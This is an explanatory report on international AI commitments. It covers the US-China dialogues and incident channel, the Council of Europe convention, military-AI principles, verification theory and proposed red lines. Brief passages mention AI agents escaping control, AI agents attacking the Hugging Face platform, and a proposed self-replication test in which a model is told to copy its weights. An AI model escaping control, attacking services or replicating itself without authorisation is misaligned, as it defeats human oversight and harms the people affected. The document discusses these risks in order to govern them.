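# International commitments on AI: which obligations states could adopt and how compliance could be monitored

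## What a mutual commitment on AI is and why states find it hard to make

A mutual commitment on artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise that two or more states make to one another about how they will develop, use or limit the technology. It might cover safety tests, warnings after an accident, trade in computer chips, or a ceiling on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives practical reasons for states to want one: to set common standards that would let AI services cross borders, to avoid the expense of an arms race, to reduce the danger that a state falling behind might start a war, and to guard against accidents or misuse too large for one country to contain.

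Governments find it harder to accept limits on AI than to endorse the principle that AI should be safe, to which few object. A state that accepts a limit gives something up and wants to know that its rivals have given it up too.

### Binding and political commitments

A binding commitment, usually a treaty, creates a duty under international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. The parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no such legal duty, though a government that breaks one may damage its reputation.

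The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is drafting conclusions on non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained for its drafting committee that whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the participants meant to bind themselves. A clause stating that the text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not, but other clauses can contradict it. The title does not settle the question either, so each "memorandum of understanding" still has to be read individually.

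A treaty usually binds a state in stages. If the treaty requires ratification, signing it shows only that the state is willing to continue the process, although the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* notes that a signatory must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. By ratifying, the state consents to be bound, and the interval between signature and ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The treaty then enters into force on the terms in its text or, if the text has none, once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. A state becomes a party only at that point. If two states sign a treaty, subject to ratification, that caps the number of AI chips each may own, neither is bound by the cap until the treaty enters into force, but buying large numbers of chips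 in the meantime might already breach the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Political commitments skip these stages, which is partly why they appeal to states in a field that changes so quickly.

### Restraint alone and restraint together

The problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. In the table, two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

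| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| State A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both states prefer joint restraint (3 each) to a joint race (1 each). But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. B can reason the same way, so both race and end up with 1 each.

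Repetition can change the result if each side can see what the other does. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one, and p the chance that its rival discovers cheating in any round. If discovery ends the deal for good, a round of cheating gains 1 and risks a loss of 2 in every round after it. Restraint is then at least as good as cheating when 2δp/(1 − δ) is at least 1. The detection chance this requires is about 6% a round when δ is 0.9 and 50% when δ is 0.5. Harack and colleagues point out that quicker detection and response have the same effect as a higher δ. The calculation assumes that punishment still hurts when it comes, which might not be true if a few months of secret racing could win a lasting lead.

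A government might also believe that an unrestrained race endangers its winner. It would then rate racing alone below joint restraint, say at 2, and would not want to cheat. But it would still fear being the only one to hold back, so it too would want evidence of whether its rival was holding back.

All of this assumes that both governments prefer joint restraint to a joint race, and some reject that ordering. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown. President Donald Trump replied the next day that the United States must keep its lead over China, and spoke of "negative forces" worrying about "things that won't happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. He told reporters on the same trip that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects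 AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that his position contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's. By early October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

A government that expects to win might score a joint race at 3.5 in the table, and no inspection scheme could then make restraint attractive to it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the same point about nuclear weapons: both sides have to be open to a deal in principle before anyone can usefully ask how to enforce it. Remarks to reporters are weak evidence of whether a state is open to a deal, since a state that hopes for better terms has reason to sound unwilling. Preferences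 can also change. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought global cooperation unlikely before a major incident, which leaves open what might happen after one.

### What an agreement could limit

Developers train an AI model by running a learning program over very large amounts of text or other data until the model performs well. They then adjust its behaviour in a shorter phase called fine-tuning. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Newer "reasoning" models do much more of their computing during inference than older models do, so a rule about training alone now covers less of what makes a model powerful.

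Each phase needs data, algorithms (the methods in the code) and compute, the computing power that specialised AI chips supply. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI chips, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 such chips performs about 10^19 a second and, if it runs without pause for 100 days, about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Half as many chips reach the same total in 200 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that an agreement can set its threshold in either total FLOP or FLOP per second. In this example, a cap on total FLOP can catch both runs, but a cap on speed may catch only the larger cluster.

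Chips are the easiest of these inputs to see because they are physical objects that draw power, and large numbers of them need large buildings. Data, by contrast, can be copied without trace, and people can carry algorithms in their heads. Few firms can make advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory they need. It is hard to draw a clear line between specialised AI chips and consumer graphics cards, because the best consumer cards perform almost as well. Satellites can find data centres but cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state could not reliably verify rules on how a rival develops and uses AI without the rival's cooperation.

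### Proving that nothing is hidden

Monitoring means collecting information about what the parties do, and verification means using that information to judge whether they are keeping their commitments. Both face the problem that it is harder to prove that something is absent than that it exists. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. But to show that it lacks one, or that no team on its territory is training a forbidden model, it has to produce evidence about places and people that nobody has identified.

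Inspectors in other fields have ways to reduce the doubt, and Harack and colleagues expect these to work for AI too. Verification starts with declarations, in which each party formally reports what it holds, because inspectors can check a specific claim about a specific site. Intelligence services look for anything the declarations leave out. When the total supply of an input such as chips is known, inspectors can also subtract what they have accounted for to see how much could remain for a secret project.

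Koopmanschap and Barten give figures from the research group Epoch AI, which used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China; the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The facilities it identified house only 15% of all the chips, though it searched only for large facilities. A remainder of millions is far too large to reassure a rival, but declarations would presumably shrink it considerably. Subtracting the known chips from the total also gives the wrong remainder if the total is wrong, as it would be if a state had a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could hide a factory for frontier AI chips today.

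### Openness and security

Verifying more of a state's compliance requires more access, which can also expose sensitive information. If a state lets inspectors confirm that every chip is at its declared address, they can count the chips, but they also get a list of military targets if the state's armed forces depend on those chips. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. Its severity depends on how sensitive the exposed information is, how much of it is unrelated to the agreement, and how much the other side's intelligence services already know.

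Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main reason why states so seldom limit their weapons. The familiar explanation is fear of cheating. They find it incomplete, because a state that wants a deal can always admit more inspectors, until cheating would be plain to see. In their model, state B might arm in secret and state A watches. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

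δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that B's secret effort succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. G is what B gains by having the new weapon instead of facing punishment, and S is the surplus the deal creates, from which A can reward B for complying. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its net gain. The faster B could arm and the more decisive the weapon, the better A's detection has to be.

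Much the same condition applies once B admits inspectors, and it sets a minimum for τ. B's security sets a maximum, because beyond a certain level of access, A learns so much about B's defences that it would gain more from attacking or out-arming B than from the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement with inspections can work. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some level of monitoring short of perfect would always support a deal.

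Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that handled both weapons concealment and Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft or armies because civilian factories could switch to military production and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen.

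The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how the trade-off between verification and secrecy can be eased. An early American proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections alarmed the Soviets and eventually the Americans themselves. The negotiators later settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

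Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that the domestic quarrel is about monitoring, since neither state will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks. That is plausible for the missile treaty, where the dispute over inspections outlasted the one over limits, but a handful of cases cannot show how often it holds. They also argue that a government set on superiority should still prefer a deal that preserves its lead at lower cost. This is less persuasive for AI than for missiles, because much of the money spent on a missile race is lost, whereas a race in AI also yields products that people pay for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

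On these criteria, AI falls between the battleship and the aircraft factory. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot see what it is computing or whether the work serves a bank or an army, and the facility also holds trade secrets. A limit on the number of chips should therefore be easier to verify than a limit on how they are used. How much proof states demand will also depend on the stakes. Harack and colleagues note that governments spent decades on verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but accepted a ban on biological weapons with no verification protocol. One reason they give is that the great powers doubted that secret violations of the biological weapons ban could seriously threaten them.

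### The parts of an agreement

A full agreement has five working parts. Suppose two states promise to notify each other before any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

- Rules fix who owes what: which runs count, whether several smaller runs for one model add up, how much notice is due.
- Monitoring supplies the evidence, through declarations, inspections, instruments or intelligence.
- Judgement decides what the evidence means. An unexplained cluster of chips might be a violation or a clerical error, and the parties may settle that themselves or leave it to an inspection body, the organisation that an agreement charges with verification.
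- Response covers what happens next, from a request for an explanation to penalties or an end to the other side's restraint. Without it, detection deters nobody.
- Exit sets the terms on which a party may leave, including how much warning it must give.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can renege openly by shutting out the inspectors before it arms. This alerts its rival at once, but also removes the rival's chance to strike while the inspectors are still inside.

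## What governments have agreed and what they are negotiating

The understandings on AI between the United States and China contain at most the first of these five parts, and only in outline. The two governments have promised to hold talks and to warn each other of serious incidents, and the American side also reports an agreement to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have set no limits on chips, training or models, and there are no inspections. A separate treaty on AI imposes binding legal duties, but it does not cover national defence, and China took no part in negotiating it.

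### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The subject of the meeting is somewhat unclear, since Brookings says it was military uses of AI and the Fudan account says it was AI risks and global governance.

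In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looked ahead to the 2026 talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes it hard for either to disown.

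The statement is a political commitment about a single decision. Both sides probably gave up little by making it, since neither is known to want a machine that can launch nuclear weapons by itself. It also has no provision for evidence of compliance, which would be hard to supply because a state that opened its nuclear chain of command to a rival would reveal some of its most closely guarded secrets.

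The Geneva channel ended when the administration in Washington changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. When Donald Trump's government took up the subject again in 2026, different officials had to start over.

### From Beijing to Washington

A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said that the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together on developing and governing the technology, but he gave no date or agenda. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi's visit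 to Washington and would cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions of the AI race.

According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators argued that the United States wanted the talks because it feared that China was pulling ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a July conference in Shanghai. They expected the United States to tighten controls on Chinese AI in any case.

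Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, on the Sunday before the summit. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent told CNBC they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent hoped the two sides could then work out protocols and reach a common view of the main risks, in which he included non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, and AI agents that escape control.

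China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In 2024, diplomats and White House security staff had handled the subject. Trade officials meet often, which should help keep the dialogue going, but a tariff dispute might now interrupt it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

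Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Each government then issued its own statement of the results.

In a fact sheet, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page readout also included an AI dialogue scheduled for November and a mechanism for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications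 between their armed forces.

The two texts match on substance, and both give little detail. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The texts differ in terminology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Yet when China's state news agency described the next summit, in November, it kept "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks and used "super intelligence" only for Trump's. The name matters little, but the White House had announced an agreement that Beijing did not then put into practice, which is a reason for caution when only one government reports a more important agreement.

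### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out American expectations on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, he said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

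Two days later China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in a state-owned newspaper, welcomed the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by advocating cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions. The new measures also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The United States is therefore already trying to limit China's compute, but unilaterally and without a matching limit on itself.

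Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also a Reuters report, quotes him describing the understanding in several ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not.

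The Chinese account does not confirm any of them. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries the readout by Xinhua, the state news agency. In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The readout does not mention an agreement on military decisions.

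Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, and official readouts leave things out, so this is not a denial. But in 2024 both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons, while here the only witness is Bessent, who had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance and so a weaker source, reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. If this is right, they probably agreed that guardrails were desirable without agreeing on a specific rule.

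The Vienna Convention leaves open the possibility that an oral agreement has legal force, but neither side has said anything to suggest that it intends to be bound by this understanding. It is safest to describe the understanding as a political commitment that one party has announced and the other has not publicly confirmed.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. The leaders discussed AI there, but neither Xinhua's readout nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials.

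Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected them to discuss the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there, but did not list AI among the topics. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The plan could include AI, but Xinhua did not describe its contents or timetable.

### What each government says it wants

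Trump rejected AI regulation in his speech to the APEC leaders. He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, and said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow anything to stifle the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House press pool reports. El Imparcial's *Trump rechaza que organismos internacionales regulen la inteligencia artificial* (2026) presented the speech as a refusal to let international bodies regulate AI, but the words quoted by IANS are broader and seem to cover domestic rules as well.

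His administration had taken a similar position at the United Nations in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

Trump most often explains his reluctance to add guardrails by saying that he wants to preserve the American lead in AI. He said so even as he agreed to the incident channel in September, according to The Straits Times. Bessent has added a security argument, saying that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks, is for American laboratories to stay ahead. He also holds developers responsible for what their systems do. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools, he blamed OpenAI's management and said that the laboratories could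 slow down whenever they liked. On this view, companies have a duty to show restraint even without a treaty.

Xi has argued for coordination on AI. At the September summit he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described much the same contrast in November. China's stated reasons are AI's security risks and the welfare of the international community. It also has an interest in shaping the institutions, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai. China also wants the technology to spread. At APEC, Xi called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth", urged governments to use AI to upgrade their industries and asked for freer flows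 of data across borders.

For now, China and the United States overlap on commitments that do not restrict AI development. The published accounts of the three summits do not show China offering limits that the United States refuses. Xi does not propose a ceiling on training, a count of chips or visits by inspectors in any of them. Trump's position is also less inconsistent than it looks, because a telephone line and a promise about military command do not restrict anything an American company might want to build.

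Brookings lists several questions that the dialogue would have to settle before it could go much further, including who takes part, how to treat open-source models, whether China may use American models, and how the talks relate to export controls on chips. The last may be the hardest, because China regards the controls as proof of bad faith, while Bessent has said that he expects "the proper chip restrictions" to stay in place.

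### The Council of Europe's treaty

In May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The European Union and eleven states outside the Council, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations. The convention opened for signature that September, and the United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but signing did not make it a party.

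The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

A party to the convention must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have procedures for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. For other private companies, it may either apply the convention's obligations to them directly or deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures".

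Three exemptions matter for frontier AI:

- National defence is outside the scope of the convention altogether.
- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

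Under the third exemption, the convention would presumably not apply to a laboratory training a very large model until the laboratory began to test or release the model. The convention also sets no compute threshold. It protects people from harmful uses of AI and was not designed to reassure governments about each other's capabilities.

Supervision is correspondingly light, with no inspections. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports its progress to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. Parties that disagree about what the text means are to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. This arrangement is common for a human rights treaty, where the main victims of a violation are a state's own residents, who can go to court. It would not be enough for a cap on AI training, because a rival government has no such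 remedy.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, both confined to non-military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish a summary report each year. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other interested groups together to discuss that evidence and compare experiences. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

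Neither body can impose a duty on a state or demand information from one. The United States nevertheless voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

The panel could still be of some use to a future agreement. Governments that want to limit dangerous capabilities first need to agree on which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and they may find it easier to accept a finding from a mixed group of scientists than from a rival's laboratory. But the panel relies on existing research and has no right to examine unreleased models, which may hold the most relevant evidence.

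### Military AI and autonomous weapons

A group of governments has held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) since 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of twenty principles. The United States and China did not. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. States are also to share information about how they oversee military AI, where consistent with their national security. The declaration is not binding, and each state judges its own conduct.

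The United States had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024, so its absence from the A Coruña document was a step back. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments at A Coruña as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. The principles in dispute were voluntary and carried no verification, which suggests that governments fear being alone in restraining themselves well before anyone proposes a hard limit.

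States are separately negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. The United States, China and Russia are all parties. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including one that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. The United States and China had thus accepted a version of the Shenzhen formula seven years before Bessent announced it, but the 2019 principle concerns responsibility, and a commander might satisfy it without approving each attack.

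In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to write the elements of a possible instrument and to report to the review conference of November 2026. The parties left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's drafts would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in accordance with the laws of war, and would regulate the rest by requiring human judgement and control appropriate to the circumstances.

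The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text that nearly all the others support. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they are not binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted there for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Even if the group adopted a protocol by consensus, it would enter into force only six months after twenty states had consented to be bound by it. Compliance would also be difficult to verify, because the same drone may wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an inspector could not tell which from the outside.

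The table sets the commitments side by side.

| Forum | What governments agreed | Does it bind? | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi meeting, Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No, political commitment | Keeping that decision in human hands | Nobody |
| Trump-Xi summit, Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | No sign that either side meant it to | Meeting and communicating; reportable incidents undefined | Nobody |
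| Trump-Xi meeting, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the American account only | No sign that either side meant it to | Unclear, as no agreed text is public | Nobody |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI | Yes, for states that ratify, once it is in force | Risk management, remedies and oversight; defence is exempt | National oversight bodies, with reports to a conference of the parties |
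| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Regular scientific assessment and discussion of non-military AI | No duties to limit AI | Nothing beyond voluntary participation | Nobody |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles on military AI, endorsed by 35 states | No, political commitment | Human responsibility, testing, training and some sharing of information | Each state for itself |
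| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Guiding principles on autonomous weapons (2019) and a mandate to draft elements of an instrument (2023) | The principles do not; a protocol would bind states that consent to it | Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons | Nobody, under the principles |

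## Turning a principle into an obligation that can be checked

Most of what governments have agreed on AI so far consists of principles. A principle gives a direction, such as keeping humans in control, and two governments can endorse it sincerely while meaning different things by it. An obligation is checkable when someone who distrusts the state that made it could look at agreed evidence and decide whether the state had kept it. To make that possible, a text has to settle six points:

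- Who owes the duty. Companies train most frontier models, so a state has to answer for them as well as for its own agencies.
- Which systems it covers. The term "artificial intelligence" takes in a spam filter as well as a frontier model.
- What it requires or forbids. Developing a system and using it are different acts, and a ban on one leaves the other open.
- At what threshold. Words like "major" and "significant" need a number, or a test that both sides can run.
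- By what date. Without one, a state that has done nothing can always reply that it is still preparing.
- What evidence shows compliance, and who collects it.

A speed limit settles all six. It applies to every driver of a motor vehicle on a particular road and forbids driving above 50 kilometres an hour from the day the sign goes up, and a camera supplies the evidence. An instruction to drive with care settles only the first two.

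Careful drafting can supply the first five points, but often not the last. For example, a ban from 1 January 2027 on any drone attack without a human's approval would be clear, but nobody outside the armed forces concerned could tell whether they were complying.

### Three texts against the list

Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions. This identifies who owes the duty, the two states, but settles almost nothing else. Bessent was speaking of "SI", short for "super intelligence", the White House's term for AI. Asked about the term in September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice and that the two sides could seek consensus as the technology developed, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).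 Superintelligence ordinarily means a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, so a lawyer could argue that the understanding does not cover today's targeting software. Probably neither leader intends that reading, but a binding text would have to rule it out.

The meaning of "involved" is a larger gap. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists decision support and targeting recommendations among the military uses of AI. An officer with ten seconds to accept a machine's recommended target is involved in the decision but may contribute nothing to it. AsiaOne also mentions "other safeguards" without naming any. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

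Article 8 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention is better drafted, and it will legally bind every party once the treaty is in force. Each party must "adopt or maintain measures" to ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risks, including ways to identify AI-generated content. A law firm's analysis on LexBlog points out that "maintain" lets a party meet the duty with laws it already had. The treaty's explanatory report suggests possible measures, such as recording where training data came from, but leaves the choice to each party. Two parties could therefore have very different laws and both claim to comply.

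Evidence of compliance with Article 8 comes mainly from each party's own report. The law firm thought enforcement against a party "seems remote", though it expected the shared forum to add public pressure. The clause on AI-generated content comes closest to a checkable duty, since an outsider could use a chatbot in the country concerned and see whether its output carries a label. Someone would first have to define the label and specify which services must apply it.

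The third text, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, comes from a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. It asks governments to agree on "red lines", uses or behaviours of AI that they would prohibit under all circumstances. One of its examples would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Scientists had proposed a similar limit in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

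This prohibition is clearer than the other two about which acts it forbids, but a developer could break it unknowingly. The developer may not know that a model can copy itself until someone has tested it, and by then the developer has already broken a ban on development. The authorisation clause is also ambiguous. If an engineer approves an automated research project on Monday and it produces a better version of the model by Friday, it is unclear whether a human has authorised the improvement.

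A negotiator could fix much of this by specifying a test. Evaluators would place the model on an isolated network and instruct it to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a second computer and start running there. The obligation might then be that no party may allow the release of a model that succeeds in more than one of a hundred attempts. This version would no longer ban development, and the results would still depend on the tools and time the evaluators gave the model. But two governments that ran the same test could at least compare their results.

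| | Shenzhen understanding, by the American account | Framework Convention, Article 8 | Suggested ban on self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The two states | Each party | Missing |
| Systems covered | Unclear, "SI" or AI | Nearly any AI system, apart from the treaty's exemptions | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves |
| Required or forbidden | Human involvement, undefined | Measures for "adequate" transparency and oversight | Development and deployment |
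| Threshold | "Major" military actions, undefined | Missing | "Significantly", undefined |
| Date | Missing | Missing for the measures; first report within two years of joining | Missing |
| Evidence | Missing | The party's own reports | Missing |

The comparison is a little unfair to the campaign, which offers its examples as illustrations and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It also wants any treaty to include verification that auditors can check and an independent body to oversee it. Some thresholds could be based on the safety policies of AI companies. OpenAI, for instance, says in its policy that it will halt development of a model above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But each company writes its own definitions, and the campaign acknowledges that someone would have to harmonise and strengthen them.

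### The end-2026 deadline

The call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its organisers launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have since signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories include leading scientists from the United States and China. They also include former presidents and ministers, but their support does not show what their successors would accept.

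The campaign's own plan had treaty talks starting at the end of 2026, although the call seems to demand a working agreement by then. Under the plan, governments would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them further at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch them. A post on the OECD's AI policy site described the aim as a political agreement, which need not be binding.

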